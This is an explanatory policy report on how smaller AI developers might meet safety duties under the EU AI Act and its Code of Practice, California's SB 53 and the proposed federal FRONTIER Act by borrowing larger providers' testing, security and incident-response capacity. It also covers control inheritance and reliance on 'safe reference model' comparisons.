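# Whether smaller AI developers can meet safety duties through arrangements with larger providers

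## Which safety duties do smaller AI developers have?

A general-purpose AI model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, images or other data, that can do many kinds of work, such as drafting a contract, writing code or answering a chemistry question. Laws in the European Union and several US states now put safety duties on the companies that build the most powerful of these models. Depending on the law, a company must test its model for severe risks (such as help with a biological weapon or a large cyberattack), protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents to an authority.

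The largest AI companies employ whole teams for each of these jobs, but many others cannot. In this report, a smaller developer is a company that trains or substantially modifies general-purpose models without frontier-scale computing power, evaluation staff or secure facilities of its own. It could get these from a larger provider, meaning an AI laboratory or cloud company that has them and can sell or lend them. The two would need an access arrangement, which is a contract or membership that lets the smaller developer use the provider's tests, computers, security or emergency staff. How much such an arrangement can do depends first on which duties the smaller developer has, and those differ a good deal between the European Union, California and the US federal government.

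### Models, training compute and weights

A model's abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers (often hundreds of billions of them) that training adjusts until the outputs are useful. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model, so legislators treat theft of the weights as a safety problem as well as a commercial loss. Some developers publish the weights of their models, which are then called open-weight models, and they cannot recall the copies.

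These duties apply to models. The European Commission's help desk for the EU AI Act describes a model as one component of an AI system, which also needs other parts, such as a user interface. A firm that only builds an interface for someone else's model therefore falls mostly outside these rules.

Legislators wanted a way to pick out powerful models before anyone had tested them, and they settled on training compute, the total number of arithmetic steps that went into training. One floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. For language models, engineers commonly estimate the total like this:

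training FLOP ≈ 6 × weights used per token × tokens of training data

Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, which is a word or part of one. The model uses two of these to read the token and about four to adjust the weights. Training a model with 200 billion weights on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP. This figure is a crude guide to danger, because better algorithms produce more capable models from the same compute, and it doesn't show whether a model can answer virology questions accurately. But a developer can calculate it before training begins.

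Suppose that this model belongs to an invented company with 60 employees and a turnover of EUR 20 million a year, which trained it on rented compute. If each rented chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second and costs $2 an hour, the training run takes about 14 million chip-hours and costs some $28 million. Six thousand chips would finish it in a little over three months. The run costs more than a year's turnover, so the company depends on investors' money and has little left for biosecurity experts or overnight security staff. Each law affects this example company rather differently.

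Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of data, for instance to make it better at legal drafting. It usually costs a small fraction of what the original training cost, but it can weaken safeguards that the original developer trained in. A company that fine-tunes or otherwise changes a model made by someone else is called a downstream modifier.

Four resources stand behind the duties:

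- Evaluation takes people who can design a test for dangerous abilities and then bring out everything the model can do, work that specialists call elicitation. A model that fails a hacking test in a lazy set-up may pass it with better tools and more attempts.
- Compute goes into the tests as well as the training, because evaluators may run a model thousands of times, sometimes for hours on one task, and then again after each large change.
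- Security means keeping the weights from outside hackers and from the company's own insiders.
- Incident response takes staff who notice that something has gone wrong, can restrict the model or switch it off, and can file a report within days or hours.

### The European Union: compute alone

Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. Article 55 then requires the company that puts the model on the market, called the "provider", to evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would; assess and reduce systemic risks; track and report serious incidents; and keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure.

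The duties do not depend on turnover or headcount, so at 2 × 10^25 FLOP the example company has the same four duties as Google. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the compute threshold, which may be well before the training run ends. A developer in Texas that offers the model in the EU has the same obligations.

A model above the compute threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its provider may try to show that it does not. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, and its help desk mentions autonomy and tool use as factors that could be decisive. The Commission may change the threshold. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

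A company will most likely show that it has met these duties by following *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025). Independent experts drafted the code, signing is voluntary, and the Commission and the AI Board (a body of member-state representatives) have confirmed it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Its Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to providers of systemic-risk models, turns the short list in Article 55 into detailed commitments. A company that doesn't sign may demonstrate compliance by other means, but the Commission expects this to involve more administrative work and less legal certainty. Both would be hard for a company of 60 people to manage.

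A 2003 European Commission recommendation defines a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME) as a company with fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most EUR 50 million or a balance sheet of at most EUR 43 million. The next size up is the small mid-cap, which the Commission defined in 2025 as a company with fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of at most EUR 150 million or a balance sheet of at most EUR 129 million. The example company is well within the SME limits. Recital 109 of the AI Act calls for simplified ways for SMEs to comply, but SMEs are not exempt from the systemic-risk duties.

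The example company could also lose SME status through its shareholders. If another business holds 25% or more of a company, the 2003 rules generally add a matching share of that business's staff and turnover to the company's own, with exceptions for venture capital funds and some other investors. If a very large cloud provider took a 30% stake in exchange for computing time, the example company would immediately lose its SME status.

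The 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act that entered into force on 27 July 2026, seems to have changed little about smaller developers' safety duties. According to the European Commission help desk's account of the original proposal, some reliefs that SMEs already had, such as simplified technical documentation, would extend to small mid-caps, another 8,250 companies. Much of the rest dealt with the timetable for high-risk AI systems (software that sorts job applicants, for example) and with which authority supervises what. The account mentions no change to the 10^25 threshold and no exemption from Article 55 for small companies. A mid-cap relying on a particular relief should still check the final text, because the proposal was negotiated before it became law.

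### US states: compute and revenue

US legislators use the term "frontier models", which Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes as large, general-purpose systems trained on vast datasets and reused across many applications. They usually set the compute threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold, and add a financial test.

The California Legislature acted first with its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53. The act addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a large frontier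 developer is one with annual gross revenues above $500 million.

Frontier developers below the revenue line mostly have disclosure duties. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report on their website, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's analysis. The report gives the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions. Large frontier developers must also include the catastrophic risk assessments they carry out under their written frameworks, but smaller developers need not have a framework and so have no such assessments to include. Developers of either size must report critical safety incidents and must not make false statements about catastrophic risk. A company with $100 million in revenue and a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations therefore has to tell the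 public what the model is for and report critical safety incidents to the state, but California does not require it to test the model first.

New York's RAISE Act, in effect from 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 are similar. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that Illinois lawmakers passed their bill shortly before a federal draft appeared in June 2026. Both laws are usually described as combining a compute threshold with the same $500 million revenue threshold, with Illinois adding annual audits from 2028 for developers above that revenue. A company near either threshold should check these figures against the enacted text.

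Other American proposals also combine a training threshold with a revenue threshold. Utah's HB 286, which failed in the state senate, set them at 10^26 operations and $500 million a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A bill in Congress would give the Homeland Security Department power to shut down AI systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers a system only if training cost over $100 million at US cloud prices and the operator earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year.

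The case for a revenue test is that much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A written framework and an outside audit cost a company with $20 million in sales nearly as much as one with $20 billion, and the smaller company may give up. But the danger comes from the model, and a start-up with one very capable model and few customers can have its weights stolen as easily as a giant can, probably more easily. American legislators have mostly accepted leaving such developers out in order to spare small firms, and the EU has not. For now, then, smaller developers need to borrow evaluators or secure facilities to satisfy the law mainly in Europe. The example company, at a fifth of the 10^26 threshold, has no frontier duties in California.

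### The federal FRONTIER Act

Congress may add a national scheme alongside or above the state laws. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, uses the 10^26 threshold and sorts developers into three tiers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office confirms that developers in each higher tier also have the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Size test, over the preceding 36 months and with affiliates | Duties that the tier adds |
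|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None beyond training, or starting to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Public transparency report for each new or substantially modified model; critical safety incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Published risk framework that covers testing, weight security and incident response; yearly independent audit; registration; regular summaries of risks from internal use |
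| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Ongoing assessment by a licensed outside verifier |

A company must meet both the revenue test and the spending test to move up a tier. The revenue threshold for the large tier is low, at a tenth of California's and counted over three years instead of one, so the billion-dollar spending threshold will usually decide which companies qualify. But a laboratory that has raised and spent several billion dollars and sold almost nothing would stay in the bottom tier, where it would need neither a framework nor an audit. The bill would therefore favour well-funded start-ups with no product yet, which is odd for a bill about catastrophic risk.

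The definition of spending covers whatever a company pays for training, fine-tuning, security or evaluation, regardless of how the company accounts for it. This includes rent for a cloud cluster and, on a plain reading, would include fees to a larger provider for testing or secure hosting. Affiliates' spending also counts, so a smaller developer controlled by a larger provider would fall into that provider's tier. An ordinary customer relationship would not have this effect.

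The bill would place light duties on bottom-tier developers, including a duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The 72 hours run from when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovery. Unauthorised access to a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident, so a bottom-tier developer would have to report a theft, although the bill gives it no express duty to guard against one. This creates an awkward incentive, because a company that monitors its systems poorly will learn of fewer incidents and have fewer to report. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model from a developer in any tier if the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

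The bill would not cover the example company, whose training run used 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If its next run were a little over five times larger, the company would enter the bottom tier. On the earlier assumptions, that run would cost about $140 million, well below the $1 billion that marks the large tier. The thresholds are unlikely to fall, because the Under Secretary of Commerce, who would administer the scheme, could raise the compute and money thresholds by regulation but not lower them.

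As of early December 2026, the bill is not yet law, and its text is about to change. Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July, and the House sent it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) record. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and saw a possible floor vote in December. Instead, a rewrite followed in November. The July version would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a version that would let more protective state laws stand, but the full text was still unavailable ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes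 the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The tiers in the table come from the July version and may not remain in the rewrite.

If Congress does not pass the bill before the session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to start again in the next one. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That makes some federal law more likely, but President Trump has objected to anything that could hinder the industry, and passing one will be difficult according to *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026). A smaller developer planning for 2027 should assume that the state laws apply as they stand.

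### Which companies are in this position

Companies like the invented one, with few staff and a very large training run, exist because they can rent compute and investors will pay for it. Their number is harder to establish, and the best public starting point is the list of signatories to the EU code. The European Commission names 21 companies that have signed the whole code, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. The signatories include Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as much smaller firms such as Aleph Alpha, Cohere, LINAGORA, Mistral AI and Pleias.

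Companies also sign for the chapters on transparency and copyright, which concern every general-purpose model, so a signature does not show that a company has a systemic-risk model. The list of signatories gives neither headcounts nor training compute. The Commission says the safety chapter matters to a "small" number of providers. Among the younger European firms, the French laboratory Mistral AI is probably the closest to a small company with systemic-risk duties, though it has grown well past 60 people. Most of the other small signatories probably train models below 10^25 FLOP and have no such duties today. So perhaps only a handful of companies have the full European duties and few resources, and that number will grow if large training runs keep getting cheaper while the compute threshold stays the same.

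Downstream modifiers are far more numerous, and the EU has exempted most of them from model providers' duties. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a modifier counts as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original model's training compute. Nous Research, a small American laboratory, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 405B to make Hermes 4 405B in 2025. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train the Llama model, so the threshold would be nearly 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, far more than this kind of fine-tuning uses.

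The American position is less clear. The FRONTIER Act's compute total includes "the original training run" and any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If the original run counts even when another company paid for it, a firm that spends a few thousand dollars adapting an open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations becomes a frontier developer and must publish reports and report incidents. If only the firm's own compute counts, almost no firm that adapts another company's model will become a frontier developer. The text allows either reading, but the narrower one fits the bill's purpose better, since its coverage thresholds are meant to cover developers whose activities present catastrophic risk.

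Developers of any size can release open-weight models. Mistral AI, Pleias and Black Forest Labs, which makes image models, have all done so. The AI Act exempts free and open-source models from some paperwork, unless they count as systemic-risk. A small developer that releases the weights of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP therefore has the full set of duties, but has lost its main means of restricting the model later. The FRONTIER Act lists releasing weights as an example of a substantial modification, provided that the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A developer that offered a frontier model through its own website and later released the weights could therefore have to publish a second transparency report.

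## Which of these duties can another company carry out?

Suppose the example company pays a large AI laboratory to test whether its new model would help someone make a biological weapon. The laboratory's staff write the questions, run the model for a month and send back the scores. Someone must still decide whether the scores are low enough to release the model, and someone must answer to the European Commission if that decision turns out badly.

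An access arrangement might therefore transfer the work, the decision or the legal responsibility. A smaller developer can usually pay another company to do the work, but can rarely hand over the decision or the responsibility. The EU code illustrates this best because it sets out the duties in the most detail.

### Work, decision and responsibility

The work is every task needed to meet a duty, such as writing test questions, watching a network for intruders or reading incident logs. Developers can usually buy it from another company because the code mostly sets standards for how well someone does the job. The appendix on evaluations in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an unofficial copy of the text, contains many such standards. Signatories must "ensure" that the evaluation team has the right expertise, enough compute and enough time (at least 20 business days for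 most risks). These standards are the same whether the team works for the developer or for another company.

A testing laboratory can't decide for a developer whether a model's remaining risks are acceptable. Under Commitment 4, signatories may develop, release or use a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must hold back, restrict or recall the model, then add protections and assess it again. A laboratory has no power to withdraw somebody else's model. It may also not know that the developer plans to connect the model to a web browser, which could change the risk.

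A developer can still give outside testers a veto over a model's release, as long as its risk framework describes the arrangement. This is probably compatible with the code, because it only adds a condition for release. A contract that automatically released the model once the testers approved it would probably not be compatible, because nobody at the developer would have determined that the risks were acceptable.

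The authorities pursue the company that is legally responsible. Article 55 of the AI Act places its duties on the company that puts the model on the market, and a private contract cannot change that. Financial regulators treat banks that outsource work in much the same way. The contract may oblige the laboratory to refund its fee or pay compensation, but the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, will still send its questions to the developer. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to request information, gain access to models and recall them start on 2 August 2026.

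A developer that has bought good work and followed every measure in the code could still be in breach of the act. Under the code's opening objectives, which Zacherl (2025) reproduces in *Code of Practice*, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

### The ten commitments

The table sorts the safety chapter's ten commitments by how much of the work another company could do. The sorting is an interpretation, since the code doesn't classify them this way.

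| Commitment | What another company could do | What the developer must still do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Adopt a safety framework | Supply a template, forecasts and drafting help | Justify its own risk limits, adopt the framework and keep to it | Shared |
| 2. Identify risks | Research possible risks and write scenarios | Settle which risks its own model poses | Shared |
| 3. Analyse risks | Run tests, estimate risks and monitor the model after release | Take part in the testing, give access and understand the results | Mostly transferable |
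| 4. Decide whether risks are acceptable | Give advice or hold a veto | Decide whether to proceed | Developer's own |
| 5. Add safety protections | Supply filters and monitoring tools | Choose protections that suit its release plans and make sure that they work | Shared |
| 6. Secure the model | Run secure data centres and watch for intruders | Choose which attackers to defend against, and control its own staff and devices | Mostly transferable |
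| 7. Send a model report to the AI Office | Supply test results and reviews | Justify the decision and submit the report | Developer's own |
| 8. Allocate responsibility | Give outside assurance to the board | Name the responsible managers and fund their work | Developer's own |
| 9. Report serious incidents | Detect incidents, keep logs and investigate causes | Decide what to report and file it on time | Shared |
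| 10. Keep records | Store and organise documents | Produce them on request and publish summaries where necessary | Shared |

Commitments 3 and 6 probably contain most of the expensive work, so the possible savings are large. Some of the analysis doesn't depend on the model. Literature reviews, incident histories and expert interviews about AI-assisted hacking are as useful to one developer as to another, so ten small companies could split the cost of one review. But each model generally needs its own tests, although a developer can skip some if its model adds no material risk over one that has already passed.

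The code limits how much of its evaluation a developer can outsource. It requires tests by independent external evaluators "in addition to internal model evaluations", with some exceptions, so a developer that sends all its testing to one outside laboratory probably falls short. The glossary does not define "internal", so a hired team working under the developer's direction might count. It is safer for at least one of the developer's own employees to help design the tests and read the results.

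A developer can also borrow much of its framework, the document that sets out how it will manage risk. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has released a template into the public domain, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). The template suggests running light tests each time a model's effective training compute doubles, but leaves a bracketed gap where the developer must justify that choice. In an earlier version, one cyberattack tier began when a model had a 50% chance of solving a hacking challenge that would take a typical expert eight hours. The example company could copy this threshold, but it would have to explain why eight hours, rather than two, is right for its own model.

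METR warns that it does not believe the template is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels. Commitment 1 requires a state-of-the-art framework, so a company that copied the template and added its own name would not comply.

The developer itself must explain in the model report why it considers the risks acceptable. It must also include the outside evaluators' reports where confidentiality terms allow, and the evaluators may tell the AI Office directly what access and resources they had. The AI Office can therefore compare the developer's account with the evaluators'.

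Record-keeping can cause trouble when an arrangement ends. A developer must keep its main documentation, including detailed descriptions of its evaluations, for at least ten years after release. If the larger provider holds the only full set of results and the contract ends in year three, the developer may be unable to answer a request from the AI Office in year nine. The developer should therefore collect copies as the work proceeds.

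A downstream modifier that changes a model enough to become responsible for it faces an extra uncertainty. The code's transparency chapter, as Zacherl reproduces it, limits a modifier's commitments to its own modification. The safety chapter has no matching recital, so a modifier cannot assume that the original developer's safety work covers the rest of the model.

### What the code offers smaller companies

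The code encourages companies to share safety work, at least in its recitals, the introductory statements that guide how people read the commitments. In the fifth recital, signatories recognise "the advantages of collaborative efficiency", for example through shared evaluation methods and infrastructure. They also accept that cooperation may involve agreements to exchange information about risks, provided the agreements protect sensitive information and comply with EU law.

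However, recitals do not waive any of the commitments. Under another recital, the commitments should be read in a way that serves the purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk, which weighs against careless sharing of duties. An arrangement that matched the wording but left nobody at the developer who understood the risk would be hard to defend under that reading.

The measures and appendices let developers rely on others a little more. When developers estimate how soon their models will reach a higher risk tier, they may use forecasts they produced with other companies. They may also accept an independent evaluator's assurance that it has enough staff, but they must still check that the evaluator has the right expertise and keeps information secure.

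SMEs and small mid-caps get some further help:

- They may give less detail in the model report, to the extent that their size and capacity make this necessary.
- One member of the supervisory board may take the main responsibility for overseeing risk, where a larger company would normally use a committee or an independent body.
- The board may review the risk process periodically, for example by approving the regular assessment of the framework, and the company does not need the internal audit function that the code describes for larger companies.
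- They may ask the AI Office for support with external evaluations and with monitoring after release.

This reduces paperwork and management time but not the expensive work. The example company may write a shorter report on its biological-weapons tests than Google would, but it must still assess the risk and test to the same standards. It could lose these concessions if the larger provider took a large stake in it.

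Support from the AI Office is also uncertain, because under the code the office "may" provide it but is not required to. In a July 2025 statement, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces with the chapter, the experts who chaired the drafting urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff, so they evidently thought it was understaffed. They also said they had drafted the chapter on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They warned that the 10^25 threshold might soon cover far more than the most advanced models, with estimates of hundreds of models within a few years. The concessions may be so modest because the drafters were mainly thinking of companies at the frontier, few of which are small.

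### A record of who does what

US federal agencies have dealt with a similar problem for years, because many of their computer systems depend on buildings, networks and clouds that someone else manages. They use a method called control inheritance. A control is a safeguard, such as a locked server room or a rule about passwords. NIST, the US government's standards institute, defines *control inheritance* in its glossary as a situation in which a system receives protection from controls that another entity develops, runs, assesses and monitors. That entity may be outside the organisation.

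Federal systems must use the catalogue of controls from NIST (2020), which divides them according to who is responsible:

- A common control protects several systems at once, and whoever supplies it also assesses and monitors it. Guards at a data centre are an example.
- A system-specific control is mainly the job of the people in charge of one system.
- A hybrid control is partly common and partly system-specific. An agency might write one template for emergency plans, for instance, and leave each system's owner to adapt it.

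Sharing controls spreads the cost over many systems, but NIST also describes its risks. If several systems rely on one common control, its failure exposes all of them. Hybrid controls create risk when it is unclear who manages which part. An organisation must also check a borrowed control's settings against its own risks, because the right label does not guarantee that the control is good enough.

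An organisation that relies on another's controls must still decide for itself whether to do so. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, requires the official who authorises a system to accept the controls it inherits before it starts operating, in a provision reproduced in ATO Pathways. At CMS, the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, the chief information officer must decide whether a system's security and privacy risks are acceptable.

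The example company could keep the same kind of record for its duties under the code. One line, about access to weights on a rented cluster, might look like this:

| Duty | Type | Cloud company's part | Developer's part | Setting to check | Accepted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only people and software that need the unreleased weights can reach them | Hybrid | Enforce multi-factor login and log every access | Decide who is on the access list and remove leavers the same day | The code requires a review at least every 6 months; the cloud company's standard is 12; the contract sets 6 | Chief technology officer, 3 March |

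The entry about settings is the most useful part of this line, because without it both companies could truthfully report regular access reviews while the developer still missed the code's six-month limit.

People can also fill in such a record without thinking. Continuum GRC, a compliance firm, says that when a cloud service inherits a control, the description should read only "inherited", and authorised reviewers then judge whether that is appropriate. One word may be enough where a government programme has already examined the supplier. The code has no approval scheme for suppliers, so a smaller developer should attach the evidence itself, such as the cloud company's latest access review.

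Inheritance also suits some duties better than others. Physical security works well as a common control because the same locked facility protects every model kept inside it. Evaluation is at best a hybrid control, because the larger provider can reuse its test questions and software but has to run them again on each developer's model.

### Can a company judge work that it cannot do?

One objection to buying so much of the work is that if the example company cannot test for biological risks itself, it may be unable to tell a good test from a bad one. In deciding that the risk is acceptable, it would then only be repeating what the laboratory told it.

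Companies often buy work they could not do themselves, but flaws in a test of a dangerous ability are easy for the buyer to miss. A badly designed test produces a low score, which is the result the developer was hoping for, so it has little reason to look further. By contrast, a firm with no engineers that commissions an office building will usually see cracks if the design is bad.

A test score can understate a model's risk if the model refused some of the tasks. Suppose the developer's framework puts any model that scores above 15% in a higher risk tier, and the laboratory reports that the model solved 12 of 100 virology tasks. If the transcripts show that the model refused 40 of the tasks because of its safety training, then it solved 20% of the 60 it attempted, and an attacker might find a way around the refusals. The laboratory should repeat the test on a version of the model without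 the safety training before anyone relies on the score.

An experienced person might find this problem in a day, while a team could need several months to design the test. The objection therefore holds for a developer with no relevant expertise, but it is much weaker for a developer that employs even one good specialist.

The code also requires details that specialist can use to check the testers' work. The model report must explain how the testers ran and scored each relevant evaluation and how they brought out the model's full abilities. It must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation. A developer needs a contractual right to get all of this from its testers. If it used its concession as a small company to stop collecting these details, it would lose its best means of checking the work.

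The code requires companies that lack security expertise to arrange regular reviews by an independent outsider, so one company can run the security while another checks it. A developer could do something similar for evaluations by having an independent evaluator repeat some of the first laboratory's tests, but it would still need someone who could interpret any disagreement between the two.

The code does not set a minimum number of staff, but its requirements imply that a small company needs at least:

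- a supervisory board member who oversees risk and has the time to question managers;
- an executive who is responsible for the model's risks and for the response to serious incidents;
- an executive who supports and monitors the risk process;
- a specialist who can help design evaluations and interpret them, probably with something like the qualifications that the code suggests for evaluators, such as a relevant doctorate or three years' work in the field;
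- someone who understands the company's security well enough to define which attackers it must withstand and to manage staff access.

In a larger company, the executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development. The version for small companies does not repeat this rule, so one person may be able to do both jobs, although that would weaken the check. If some people fill more than one role, the example company could perhaps manage with three or four knowledgeable people among its 60 staff, plus the board member.

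That estimate is tight because every signatory must assess the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, large cyberattacks, loss of human control over the model, and large-scale manipulation, and few specialists know all these subjects well. The code already requires a safety margin that accounts for weak elicitation and other uncertainties. A company whose specialist knows cyberattacks but not virology should set a wider margin for biological risk, even if this means holding back a model that a better-staffed developer could release.

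## Can a smaller developer rely on safety results for another company's model?

A developer can avoid some testing by showing that its new model is no more dangerous than one that has already passed an assessment. Large laboratories use this method with their own models. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, calls it a relative capability assessment. For instance, a company might check whether a new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks (standard sets of questions with fixed scoring) than a model it previously judged safe enough to release.

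The EU code gives this kind of comparison a formal effect. A model that has already passed can serve as a "safe reference model", and a new model that compares well enough with it becomes a "similarly safe or safer model" with lighter duties. The reference model may belong to another company, so a smaller developer could benefit from expensive work that a larger provider has already done. But the developer must know a great deal about the reference model, which is rarely possible when the other company keeps the weights secret.

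### What the developer has to show

Under the code's second appendix, which Zacherl reproduces, a model can serve as a safe reference for a particular risk if:

- it went on the market before the code's publication on 10 July 2025, or it has completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its model report;
- the developer has "sufficient visibility" into it, which covers its architecture, abilities, tendencies and safety protections;
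- there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The developer then compares its own model with the reference. The new model is similarly safe or safer if:

- the developer has looked for risks and foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause harm;
- the new model scores no higher than the reference, "within a negligible margin of error", on benchmarks of general ability and of abilities specific to the risk;
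- the developer knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or protections that could materially increase the risk, and has no other reason to think that the risk is higher.

The developer may disregard small increases in ability that add no material risk. It compares the models separately for each risk, so a model could count as similarly safe on biological weapons but not on cyberattacks.

The code's ordinary standards for evaluations, including proper elicitation, still apply to the "light-weight" benchmarks. A developer therefore shouldn't just compare its own model's score of 38% with a published score of 41%. The larger provider may have given its model a search tool and ten attempts at each question, while the developer allowed one attempt and no tools. With the same help, the developer's model might have scored 50%. The developer should run both models in the same set-up, or have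 somebody else do so.

### What the status saves

| Duty under the code | If the model is similarly safe or safer |
|---|---|
| Have independent external evaluators test the model | Not required for that risk |
| Give outside evaluators free access after release, including to the version with the fewest protections | Not required for that risk |
| Update the model report at least every six months, for the company's most capable models | Not required if the status covers every risk identified |
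| Publish a summary of the model report, where necessary to reduce risk | Not required |
| Publish a summary of the framework, where necessary to reduce risk | Not required if all the company's models have the status |
| Identify risks, evaluate the model internally and estimate the risks | Still required |
| Decide whether the risks are acceptable and add protections | Still required |
| Send the AI Office a model report, including a justification of the comparison | Still required |
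| Report serious incidents and keep records | Still required |

The example company would probably save the most on external evaluation, because it would not have to recruit independent experts in virology or hacking and support them for weeks. It would still need to run its own evaluations, since none of the measures expressly excuses it from doing so. But it could argue for shorter internal tests, because the code mentions "reduced" parts of the assessment and, under one recital, the level of scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk.

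The company must also update its model report whenever something materially undermines its case for release. For example, if it gave the model a web browser after release, the old comparison might no longer be valid, and the company would have to complete a new assessment before offering that version.

A reference model can lose its status, for example if researchers discover that it gives real help with nerve agents. A developer relying on it then has six months to find another reference or to carry out everything it had skipped. Six months is normally long enough to organise the missing tests, but if a dozen small developers had chosen the same reference, they would all be looking for evaluators at once.

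The developer also has to find out that there is a problem. If the reference is its own model, it will usually know first. A larger provider might keep the problem confidential while it works on a fix, so a contract for this kind of arrangement should require the provider to tell the smaller developer within days.

The code uses a separate, much simpler comparison for security. A model is exempt from the whole security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it. The developer does not have to show that the downloadable model is safe. This exemption could be more useful than similarly safe status to a company whose model is clearly behind the best open-weight models.

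### Why another company's closed model rarely qualifies

The code assumes a developer has sufficient visibility into a model if it built the model itself or has all the information, including the weights, that it would need to carry out the full risk assessment.

The code has no checklist of this information. But judging from what evaluators must receive and what a model report must contain, a larger provider would have to hand over roughly the following:

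- the weights, including those of any version without safety training;
- the architecture, the training method and relevant parts of the training data;
- the system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation) and the rules that the model should follow;
- past evaluation results, with enough detail to show how the testers elicited the model's abilities;
- the safety protections and their known weaknesses;
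- what the provider knows about how customers use the model, and about incidents and near misses.

A laboratory that shared all this would be giving a possible competitor its main product, along with a guide to defeating its safeguards. It would also make its own security duties harder to meet, because the code requires it to keep a register of every place where unreleased weights are stored and to run background checks on employees and contractors who might gain access to them. Few laboratories would accept this for a fee, though one that owned much of the smaller company might.

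The developer could instead argue that it has sufficient visibility without the weights. The larger provider might run agreed benchmarks on a version that doesn't refuse questions, share the answer to each question, and let the developer's specialist read the evaluation records on site. The code does not rule this out, but the developer must add a safety margin wide enough to cover what it does not know about the reference model. With this much access, it should expect to need its own model to score clearly lower than the reference model. If it had only a public interface and a published report, it would probably have no convincing case for a risk as serious as biological weapons.

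The status is much more useful to a company that has already assessed a model of its own. A large laboratory that releases a smaller, cheaper version of its flagship already has full visibility into the flagship. The example company has no assessed model of its own to refer to for its first release. But it could pay once for a thorough assessment of its strongest model, including external evaluation, and later use that model as the reference for weaker ones.

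### When an open-weight model can serve as the reference

A smaller developer can download an open-weight model's weights, examine its architecture, train away its refusals and run any test it likes. This comes much closer to sufficient visibility than access through an interface. The code's assumption may still not apply, because the smaller developer cannot tell from the weights what data the model was trained on or how the original developer tested it. The smaller developer would have to explain why it knows enough without that information.

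It is harder to find an open-weight model that meets the code's acceptance condition and is also strong enough. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, can meet the condition because of its release date, without any assessment under the code, as long as nobody has good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. But training methods have improved since then, so a model trained in late 2026 with the example company's 2 × 10^25 FLOP would probably outscore it, even though Meta used about twice as much compute.

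A newer open-weight model would be a closer match, but if it came out after 10 July 2025, its developer must have completed the code's full assessment and sent the AI Office a model report. A company that hasn't signed the code probably hasn't done this in the required form. The best candidates are therefore recent open-weight models from signatories with systemic-risk duties, and there may be very few.

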